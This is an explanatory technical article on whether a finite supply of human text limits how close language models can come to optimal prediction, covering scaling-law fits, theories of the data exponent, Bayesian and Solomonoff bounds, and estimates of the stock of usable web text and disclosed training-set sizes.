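# Data-constrained scaling: does a finite supply of human text limit how close language models come to optimal prediction?

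## Text prediction, the loss law and the limit of unlimited data

Data-constrained scaling is the study of how language models improve when training text is scarcer than computing power. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, about four or five characters in English. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. These predictions have improved very regularly as models and their training text have grown, but the supply of human text is finite. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by about 3 percent, while the computing power developers spend on pretraining (the long first stage of training, on text prediction)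 grows fourfold.

Can a model trained on a finite amount of human text get arbitrarily close to optimal prediction, or does a gap remain no matter how much compute is used? The question matters for both practice and theory. Some theoretical arguments about what language models must be like apply to perfect predictors, and nobody has shown that finite text is enough to produce one.

### Loss and the entropy floor

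The surprise at a token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. Surprise is zero when p is 1, 0.69 nats when p is one half, and 4.6 nats when p is one in a hundred. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprise per token on text outside the training set, and lower is better.

Suppose a source of text continues the words "she poured the" with "tea" half the time, "milk" a quarter of the time and "wine" a quarter of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has an average surprise of ln 3, or 1.099 nats. An overconfident model that gives "tea" 80 percent and the others 10 percent each does worse, at 1.263 nats. A model with exactly the right probabilities scores 1.040 nats, and no model can do better on average, because the next word varies even when the preceding words are the same. This minimum is the entropy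 of the source at this point.

The same split holds for every model and every source. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives it as an exact identity:

loss = H(Y|X) + average over X of KL(P‖Q)

Here X is the preceding text, Y is the next token, P is the source's true probabilities and Q is the model's. H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy of the next token, which does not depend on the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only where Q equals P. In the example it is 0.059 nats for the model that spreads its probability evenly and 0.223 nats for the overconfident one. The entropy term is called the *entropy floor*, and any loss above it is *reducible loss*. For human writing, the "source" is an idealisation, a probability distribution that stands in for whatever leads people to write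 what they write.

### The law and its two fits

The most widely used description of how loss falls toward the floor comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who worked at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

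L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible transformer (the standard neural-network design for language models) with N parameters, which is too small to represent everything in the source. The *data term*, B/D^β, is the further loss added because the model is actually trained with one pass over D tokens and falls short of that best transformer. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the form by splitting the loss into these three parts. Results for simpler settings suggested that the last two terms might shrink with exponents of about one half. The fitted exponents were smaller, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the terms shrink more slowly. The other fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

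The data term combines the loss from having too little text with the loss from making too few training updates. In a single pass over fresh text, the amount of text and the number of updates increase together. Hoffmann and colleagues worked in what they called the infinite data regime, where a run uses fewer tokens than the corpus holds. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes their law as assuming that every training token is unique. Hoffmann's team departed slightly from that assumption when testing its conclusions. It trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which included 3.4 passes over the Wikipedia portion of the data.

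Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in an original figure, excluded five whose models had seen very little text for their size, and fitted the same formula again. Their constants differed from the originals by well more than chance would explain. One cause was rounding, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that the optimiser had stopped before it converged. The early stop also explains why the 2022 confidence intervals were so narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

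The table compares the unrounded original constants with the refit. It includes standard errors for E and β, the two constants whose individual changes Besiroglu and colleagues found statistically significant. B changed by a much larger amount, but its standard error in the refit is about 1,300. The lower rows show the results of each formula for Chinchilla's size and token count.

| | Original fit, 2022 | Refit, 2024 |
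|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (± 0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (± 0.02) |
| Model-size term for Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Implied loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The fits differ by only 0.05 nats on Chinchilla's loss, but on what matters here, how much of that loss more text could remove, they differ by almost a factor of two.

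The exponent β determines how much more text is needed to shrink the data term. Halving the term requires D to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). With the original β, rounded to 0.28, halving the term takes about 12 times as much text, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much. With the refitted β of about 0.37, the factors are under 7 and about 540. On either fit the data term is positive for every finite D, so if D stays fixed and N grows without limit, the loss settles at E + B/D^β. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a variant in which only the larger of the two shortfalls counts, instead of their sum. In that variant, a bigger model stops helping once the shortfall from limited text is the larger one.

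### What the fitted E is worth

E is the loss at which a fitted curve flattens out when extended to infinite models and infinite data, far beyond any run. It is an extrapolation, though people often quote it as a measurement of the entropy of text.

The value therefore depends on which runs go into the fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five omitted runs back, E rose from 1.82 to 1.89 and β from 0.366 to 0.452. A newer fit in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) used models of 14 to 600 million parameters on the Dolma-3 corpus and gave E = 1.35, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 1.6. That estimate is not directly comparable with the other two, since the text and the tokens differ, but its interval is 0.6 nats wide, more than twice the whole reducible loss that either of the other fits assigns to Chinchilla.

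The choice of formula can matter even more. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on program code and fitted two formulas to the models' losses. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a floor of 0.2193, while a more flexible formula, Farseer, gave a floor of less than a millionth of a nat. Farseer fitted slightly better (a mean error of 0.82 percent against 1.03) and also did better on three larger runs that were not used in the fitting. Luo and colleagues think a floor near zero is plausible because almost every passage of 4,095 tokens in a finite corpus occurs only once, so the next token is fully determined. That is true of the corpus, and it explains how a model could memorise its training set. But loss measures performance on new text, and in new code the same passage might continue differently, so the argument gives no reason to believe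 that code has no entropy.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that the problem remains even when the formula is settled. On artificial data, they found two fits, both within 1 percent of the best achievable fitting error, that differed by a factor of about 75 in the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the training range. On four sets of real runs, fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Errors in the floor, E, also affect the exponents. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out of a fit to six models of the open Pythia series changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two.

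A model's loss on fresh text cannot, on average, be lower than the entropy of that text, so every measured loss gives an upper bound on this floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats the floor for its test text as an unknown value between 0.593 bits per byte, an estimate extrapolated from publicly released models, and 0.638, the loss of the best reference model (Kimi-K2-Base, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). At 4.5 bytes per token, the difference is about 0.14 nats per token, roughly the size of Chinchilla's entire data term in the original fit.

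There may be no single entropy floor. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the average surprise per character falls as four models receive more preceding text. For web pages it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, while for poems it seemed to reach a plateau. They consider the web result consistent with an old conjecture that entropy per character approaches zero as context grows without limit, though the fall is slow. An entropy floor therefore depends on the kind of text, the length of context and, when measured per token, the tokenizer. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) obtains 2.56 nats per token from a language model. This is a loss achieved on different text, so it is another upper bound on entropy and does not contradict an E of 1.69 or 1.82.

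### Floor, optimum and plateau

"The best possible loss" can mean three different things when text is finite. One is the entropy floor, which is the loss of a predictor that has the source's own probabilities. It does not depend on how much text anyone has collected.

The *corpus-limited optimum* is the best expected loss that any method could reach from a given corpus and given prior assumptions, with unlimited computation. Xu and Raginsky (2020) formalize this idea in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*. The minimum excess risk is the difference in expected loss between the best prediction from n observed examples, Zⁿ, and the best prediction by someone who knows the source's parameters, W. It does not depend on any algorithm, is never negative and never grows as data accumulate. For cross-entropy loss it equals I(W; Y | X, Zⁿ), the information W would add about the next outcome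 Y once the context X and the examples are known. When W consists of d numbers and the source varies smoothly with them, the minimum excess risk shrinks roughly as d/(2n). For a coin of unknown bias, even the best method has an expected excess loss of about 0.005 nats on the next toss after seeing 100 tosses.

This framework fits text only in part, and its definition applies more readily than its rate. Xu and Raginsky assume that examples are independent and that the source is drawn from the prior. A rate of d/2n would also mean a data exponent of 1, far from the 0.28 to 0.45 of the fits above.

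A *data-limited plateau* is the loss at which a given training method stops improving on a fixed corpus, however much compute it gets. Kim and colleagues estimated such plateaus by extrapolation for a corpus of 200 million tokens. They estimated a plateau of 3.43 for training ever larger single models with a strong penalty on large parameter values, and 3.27 for averaging the predictions of ever more separately trained 300-million-parameter models. Since both methods used the same text, 3.43 was a limit of the training method rather than the corpus, and 3.27 may not be the corpus's limit either.

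On average over the sources that the prior allows, any method's plateau is at or above the corpus-limited optimum, which is at or above the entropy floor. Better methods can bring the plateau closer to the optimum, but lowering the optimum itself requires more information about the source. The data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' law describes one method, a single pass over fresh text, so if E is right, the term probably overstates the loss that a finite corpus makes unavoidable.

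### The optimality argument

Several theoretical claims about language models have the same form: training lowers the loss, a predictor at the minimum must have some property, and so trained models will come to have that property as they improve. The property differs between arguments. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), for instance, starts from sources with hidden states that govern which tokens appear. Optimal prediction for such a source means working out how probable each hidden state is, given the text so far, and how each state translates into next-token probabilities. The second step of the argument needs care, since a property of a model's output need not be a property of its internal workings. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor can lack a full summary of the hidden state at the last stage before its output.

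The argument also assumes unlimited data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states that if training succeeds, the model's probabilities converge to the true ones, the KL term goes to zero and the loss converges to the entropy of the data. Under the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that happens only if N and D both go to infinity. Developers can keep increasing N for as long as they can pay for it, but D, counted in distinct tokens of human text, is finite. The model's loss therefore stays above the minimum that the theorem assumes, and the size of the gap does not show where the errors are. An average excess of 0.1 nats per token could be a slight error at every token or an error of 10 nats at one token in a hundred.

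## Why a finite corpus leaves some predictions undetermined

If a source of text had a fixed number of unknown quantities, a learner could estimate them quickly from a finite corpus. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that for ordinary models with finitely many parameters, the excess loss falls as 1/n with the number of examples n, or as 1/√n under some ways of scoring errors. At the 1/n rate, doubling the data halves the excess loss. At the data exponents fitted to language models, 0.28 and 0.37, doubling the data removes only about 18 to 22 percent of it. Hutter conjectures that exponents this small require data of unbounded complexity, meaning that there is always more to learn however much data a learner has seen.

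### Patterns too rare to have appeared

Hutter's model is about the simplest that behaves this way. Each example contains one pattern from an infinite list. Each pattern has one correct answer, and knowing it doesn't help predict the answers for other patterns. The learner memorises the answers it sees, so it answers correctly if the pattern has appeared before and fails otherwise. Its error rate is therefore the probability that the next pattern is new, which statisticians call the *missing mass*.

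Suppose the k-th most common pattern has probability p_k = c·k^−(1+a), where a is positive and c makes the probabilities sum to one. The missing mass after D independent draws follows in four steps.

1. The chance that all D draws miss pattern k is (1 − p_k)^D, or about e^(−D·p_k). This is close to one when D·p_k is far below one, and close to zero when it is far above.
2. The boundary between seen and unseen patterns therefore lies near the rank k* at which D·p_k = 1. Solving for the rank gives k* = (cD)^(1/(1+a)).
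3. The missing mass is roughly the total probability of the patterns beyond k*, which is about (c/a)·k*^(−a).
4. Putting in the value of k* gives a missing mass proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)).

The sharp cut-off in the third step affects the constant but not the exponent. Setting a/(1+a) equal to 0.28 gives a = 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39 (the refitted exponent gives a = 0.58). With a = 0.39, the missing mass is almost exactly D^−0.28, which is about 2 percent after a million draws, 0.3 percent after a billion and 0.04 percent after a trillion. The number of patterns seen grows as D^0.72. Doubling the corpus therefore adds about 65 percent more patterns but removes only 18 percent of the missing mass, because the new patterns are rare.

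The result depends on the long tail of rare patterns. If the list of patterns is finite, the error eventually falls exponentially, and if the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. The patterns also can't simply be words, because Hutter found that word frequencies in a book were roughly inversely proportional to rank. That means a ≈ 0, and at that value the formula predicts no decline in error. The value 0.39 is therefore inferred from the loss curve, and nobody has measured it in text.

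Hutter finds that when the correct answers vary at random, the loss gains an entropy term and a 1/n term for estimating probabilities, while the slow power law remains. The resulting loss is close to the form E + B/D^β. But Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, since a learner that only memorises cannot generalise.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, adapted the idea to neural networks by replacing memorised patterns with "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or a method of addition. A network acquires a quantum once its training set contains at least τ examples that use it. The second step above becomes D·p_k = τ, which moves the boundary but does not change the exponent.

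Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Networks learned the common subtasks first, and each one fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. So the mechanism works in data built to contain it, but the evidence from language is weaker. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change a small language model's parameters in training. The group sizes fell with rank with an exponent of 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08 and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2. On most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes instead of at one, which fits the theory only if those tokens depend on many quanta.

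A sharper test compares the values of a implied by model size and by data. In this model, a network's size limits how many quanta it can hold, and the exponent for model size is a itself. The original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues implies roughly consistent values, 0.34 from model size and 0.39 from data, but the refit's values of 0.35 and 0.58 disagree. Michaud and colleagues, writing before the refit, judged the exponents across published studies too messy to settle the matter. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model also usually underestimates the exponent for the number of training steps.

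The model also assumes that quanta are independent, but real skills build on one another. For artificial languages with rules nested in layers, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an S-shaped learning curve instead of a power law.

### Other explanations of the exponent

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives slow learning from a statistical property of long texts. Under Hilberg's hypothesis, the entropy of a passage of t tokens has one part proportional to t and another that grows as t^h, with h below one. Texts therefore keep revealing lasting new information, at a declining rate. Dębowski proves that if this holds and certain limits on model size and compute apply, the data exponent cannot exceed 1 − h for any model design. Estimates from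 compression programs put h near 0.8, which would cap the exponent at about 0.2.

The fits to Hoffmann's runs exceed that cap. Perhaps the estimate of h is too high, since a compression program's slow learning may inflate it. The theorem also concerns the hardest later text for a given training set, while ordinary test sets resemble the training text. Dębowski also concedes that the justification for the assumption about compute is fragile.

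*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* proposes that a finite corpus limits how much preceding context a model can learn to use. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−κ. Estimating it from D tokens introduces noise of about 1/√D, so the correlation is detectable only up to a distance n* proportional to D^(1/(2κ)). As n grows, the uncertainty about the next token given the last n tokens falls toward a limit, and the gap above that limit shrinks as n^−γ. A model that uses the last n* tokens well and nothing before them therefore has an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2κ)).

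Both exponents can be measured from the text, so the theory has no parameters to fit to the loss curves. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88, which gives a data exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and κ is 0.94, which gives a data exponent of 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch on each collection followed the predictions closely.

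On this account, extra text lets a model use longer contexts, and errors in using nearby tokens shrink faster than the total loss. On the rare-pattern account, the model instead learns uncommon patterns from the extra text, however far back the clue is. The experiments support the longer-context account within the range they tested. When rescaled by γ and κ, the loss curves for different context lengths collapsed onto a single curve, and for contexts of up to 12 tokens the losses approached their limits faster than the overall loss did. But the usable context in these runs reached only a few tens of tokens, and the predicted exponents are far below those fitted to large models. With an exponent of 0.141, halving the excess loss takes about 140 times as much text, compared with 12 times at 0.28.

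A power law in the loss does not prove that the data contain one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* notes that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law loss curves for random walks on graphs, where the data have no explicit power law.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute the exponent to the training process. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. When the right answer is nearly certain, the training signal through softmax fades as the model improves. Liu and Gore argue that this makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, largely regardless of the data. In a single pass, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the data exponent should also be one third, which lies between 0.28 and 0.37. When they let the exponent vary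 in fits to four Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. They suggest that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, and that pretraining may run short of steps before it runs short of text. More passes over the same text could then lower the loss.

Single-pass curves cannot settle this, but they do limit the possible answers. The best training on D tokens must do at least as well as one pass over them. So if single-pass loss keeps falling with an exponent of one third, the best loss from a fixed corpus cannot keep falling with an exponent of only 0.14 on the same kind of text. Either the slow exponent increases at larger scale, or single-pass loss eventually falls more slowly than the one-third law predicts. The runs used to estimate the slow exponents are too small to show which.

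### The best prediction from a finite corpus

The corpus-limited optimum does not depend on the training method. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of candidate sources and a weight for each, its prior probability, and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each token, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the token, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Li and Teng (2026) recall in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that no predictor has a lower expected loss, averaged over sources drawn with the prior weights. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the initial weights eventually stop mattering as observations accumulate, as long as the true source's weight is not zero.

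Suppose the predictor gives equal weight to two candidate sources that differ only in whether the mayor of a village is called Ruth or Mark. Until some text names the mayor, it gives each name a probability of one half. At the first mention, its log loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. That mention reduces the wrong candidate's weight to zero, so the predictor has no excess loss afterwards. No amount of computation can avoid the initial excess, because the earlier text contains no evidence about which name is correct.

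The same reasoning applies to Dębowski's Santa Fe process, an earlier model than Hutter's, which has infinitely many facts. Each token consists of a number k and the answer to question k, which is set once by a fair coin flip. If k follows the rare-pattern distribution and the predictor knows that distribution, the least possible excess loss is exactly ln 2 times the missing mass. With a = 0.39, this is about 0.014 nats per token after a million tokens. In this source, the slow power law comes from the corpus itself, so better training cannot improve on it.

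### Solomonoff's bound

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior broad enough to cover almost any source. The version used here includes every source whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Each source has a weight of at least 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Simple sources start with more weight than complicated ones.

The resulting bound has a short proof, which Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives for any finite set of symbols. Call the true source μ, its prior weight w and the weighted average ξ. Since w·μ(x) is one of the terms added up to make ξ(x), the average gives every text x a probability of at least w·μ(x). Hence ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w), however long the text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the expected value of this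 logarithm is the sum of the expected excess losses at successive tokens. Therefore

sum of expected excess losses ≤ ln(1/w) ≤ K ln 2 nats.

To learn the source, the predictor incurs a one-time loss of ln 2 nats per bit of the source's description, as it did to learn the mayor's name.

An average excess of 0.01 nats per token over 3×10^14 tokens totals 3×10^12 nats, or about 4.3×10^12 bits. The bound guarantees that average only if K is below this total, which is about 540 gigabytes, or the storage for 270 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, the same guarantee requires K to be below 2×10^10 bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. If K is larger, the bound doesn't guarantee an average excess this low, though the excess could still be small, for instance if most of the program deals with matters that rarely come up.

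Nobody knows K for human text, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for a source. The predictor itself is also uncomputable. Programs can approximate it, but not to a precision fixed in advance. Li and Teng show that if an approximation's total expected loss exceeds that of the universal average by η bits, its total squared prediction error on one particular source can be of order η·2^K. They take an opening that is very unlikely overall but certain under one source, and replace the predictions after it with uniform guesses. This barely changes the average loss but makes the predictions for that source useless. Averaged over sources with the prior weights, the extra error is only of order η, so a good average does little to limit the error on rare, complicated sources.

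The bound also requires the source to have a fixed, finite description. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, relaxes this requirement slightly. If the true source is within a total of c nats of a computable one, the bound rises by c. If the source depends smoothly on d unknown real numbers, the total excess grows only with the logarithm of n, which agrees with the d/(2n) rate per example. The guarantee is weaker when a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits in a sequence, a case Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) study in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The predictor's errors on those bits go to zero, but the bound on their summed squares is exponential in the length of the pattern's program. For patterns that a program can compute within a fixed time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a polynomial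 bound.

The Santa Fe process has no finite description, because no finite program can contain an endless list of coin flips. Solomonoff's bound therefore does not apply to it. Its total excess grows with the number of distinct facts seen, as D^0.72 when a = 0.39, so ten times the text gives roughly five times the total excess. Summing the fitted data term over a growing corpus gives the same growth. An optimal predictor of a source with finite K could not show this growth forever. If human text has a finite description, the data term's slow decline must either steepen at some scale or come from training methods instead of the corpus. But human text may have no finite description, because people keep writing about new events that no earlier text implied.

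### What more text would supply

More text of the same kind slowly closes gaps in rare facts, and the size of the remaining gap can be estimated. The missing mass is the probability that a new sample is one not yet seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate, which takes this probability to be roughly the fraction of samples that occur exactly once. For example, if a fifth of the statements in a large sample of people's birthdays give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the sample, about a fifth of further statements from the same source will give birthdays that the sample lacks. The method needs no assumption about how the frequencies fall with rank. Chance matters little in large samples, since by a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by half a percentage point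 is below one in ten billion with a million independent samples. But web documents are not independent samples. Copied pages make facts look better attested than they are, so a raw count would tend to understate the missing mass.

Counting unseen statements can also overstate what is undetermined. Dębowski's derivation assumes that each unit of knowledge contains information that the earlier units do not imply, but real facts often constrain one another. For example, a person's school year narrows down their year of birth. Learning a skill can determine even more unseen statements. A model may need many examples to learn addition, but it can then complete sums that no text contains. Extra text helps with skills that have so far appeared too rarely to learn, but adds little to those the model already has.

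Adding more text of the same kind can't supply facts that such text never records. For example, perhaps nobody wrote down the temperature of one kitchen on one afternoon. If no later text depends on that temperature, a model can reach the entropy floor without knowing it. If a single letter mentions it and no other text ever does, the token stating it is effectively random, and the loss on that token is part of the floor. The temperature contributes to reducible loss only if it keeps affecting what people write. Even then, a model has to guess it until the corpus includes a text that reveals it or the model receives another kind of data, such as a thermometer log.

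## How much human text exists and how far it could take a model

The data term falls as D grows, so the supply of text limits how low it can go. The best-known estimate of that supply comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how many tokens of public human text exist and forecast when training sets would reach that size. The figures that follow come from their 2024 revision, which substantially changed both the estimate and the forecast.

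### From web pages to usable tokens

Nobody can count the pages of the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. If a word occurs in 1 percent of a large sample of web documents and Google reports 2 billion results for it, the index should hold about 200 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The estimate also depends on the source of the result counts, because Google's programming interface, which they used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page.

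An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Multiplying the central estimates gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When Villalobos and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in each factor, they got 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl itself holds about 130 trillion.

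The indexed web leaves out most of what people write on social media and other closed sites. To estimate the text on the whole web, Villalobos and colleagues started with what users uploaded in 2024, which they put at 180 to 500 trillion tokens. They scaled that figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years to get a total of 3,100 trillion tokens.

These are raw counts, and much of the text is of little use for training. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model did best when its developers kept only a tenth of the web data. From this and similar results, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text without much harm to the model. That leaves 50 to 200 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens, with a middle value of about 100 trillion. This estimate may be too high, because the percentages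 refer to text without duplicates, while the raw count covers every indexed page. Some sources yield an even smaller share. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a crawl of about 10 billion PDF files, of which the first filters kept 620 million.

The last adjustment is for repetition, since developers can train on the same text several times. Experiments had suggested that repetition could make a corpus as useful as, at most, 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. Reaching the upper end would take a very large number of inefficient passes, so Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper end to 5. With both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

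The estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore measures effective data, which already includes the benefit of repetition. Epoch AI's summary gives that benefit as a factor of 2 to 5, which implies 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens. Multiplying 300 trillion by a number of epochs would count repetition twice.

The original 2022 estimate was far lower, at about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers were expected to use up by 2024. Epoch AI attributes the increase to two findings. The first, that carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections such as books and papers, raised the estimated stock fivefold. The second is that training on the same text more than once does little damage.

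### The forecast and the disclosed training sets

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and by 2024 the largest typically held about 10 trillion tokens. They estimate that the stock of text grows by only 0 to 10 percent a year. Because demand grows so much faster than the stock, the exact size of the stock has little effect on when it runs out. Doubling it would delay that date by about ten months.

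The past trend cannot continue if computing power stops keeping up, so they added a second projection. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the best use of a compute budget C calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6).

A training run of 5×10^28 operations would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight and estimated a median date of 2028 for using up the stock. Epoch AI gives an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. It would run out in 2027 at five times the recommended ratio and in 2025 at a hundred times.

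If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach about 58 trillion in 2026. The text training sets whose sizes developers have disclosed are smaller. Microsoft AI trained its model on 30 trillion tokens of human text and code, and then on 3.55 trillion in a later stage. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports more than 32 trillion for both of its V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports 33 trillion for the larger one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the training summary of an open model, lists 17 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) lists 12.5 trillion, but the model's tokenizer packs more text into each token, and the same text would come to over 15 trillion with the tokenizers the paper uses for comparison.

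Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and DeepSeek used 33 trillion in 2026, so growth was about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2032, the end of the forecast range. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, they would reach it around the end of 2028. However, two models from different companies are a weak basis for a trend. The leading American developers also disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the model's text at "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the three bands on the form. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists no such summary for some other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because the lab could not find one. The largest training sets may therefore be well above 33 trillion tokens.

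The disclosed totals also count tokens processed, not unique human text. Microsoft AI trained on some of its sources more than once. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens for the largest model from the American company Arcee. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* reports that over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text went into it. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives 45 trillion for the model Inkling, but that total includes images, audio and video. So the disclosed runs have used at most about a third of the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens in the filtered web, but they have already used three times the 10 trillion that Epoch AI took to be the whole high-quality stock in 2022.

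### What changes the usable supply

People add text slowly. Google's index showed no clear growth over a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits the index's size. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

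Some of the growth now comes from AI-written text. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl had collected since 2021. Of the pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. Among those with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. The 35 percent figure is less certain because the researchers found dates on only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and these are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. Stanford's AI Index gives a higher estimate of the AI-written share of newly published web content, 52 percent.

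If the web grew by 5 percent a year and 35 percent of the new text came from AI, human text would account for about 3.3 percentage points of that growth. People may be writing as much as before, with the machine-written pages added on top, but developers who want human text have to separate it from the rest. Microsoft AI filters out AI-written pages, and DeepSeek removes mass-produced pages. Whatever harm AI text does in training, it doesn't reduce the stock of older human text. It is also unevenly spread. In early 2026 Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 9 percent of .com pages but only about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

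Access also limits the supply of text, and the forecast makes no deduction for pages whose owners refuse to let AI developers copy them. Owners usually refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Microsoft AI's crawler obeys it, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) states the same policy. The Apertus developers also filtered their data for compliance and still had 17 trillion tokens, in over 1,000 languages. Respecting these refusals therefore leaves enough text for a large model, though perhaps not for one ten times larger.

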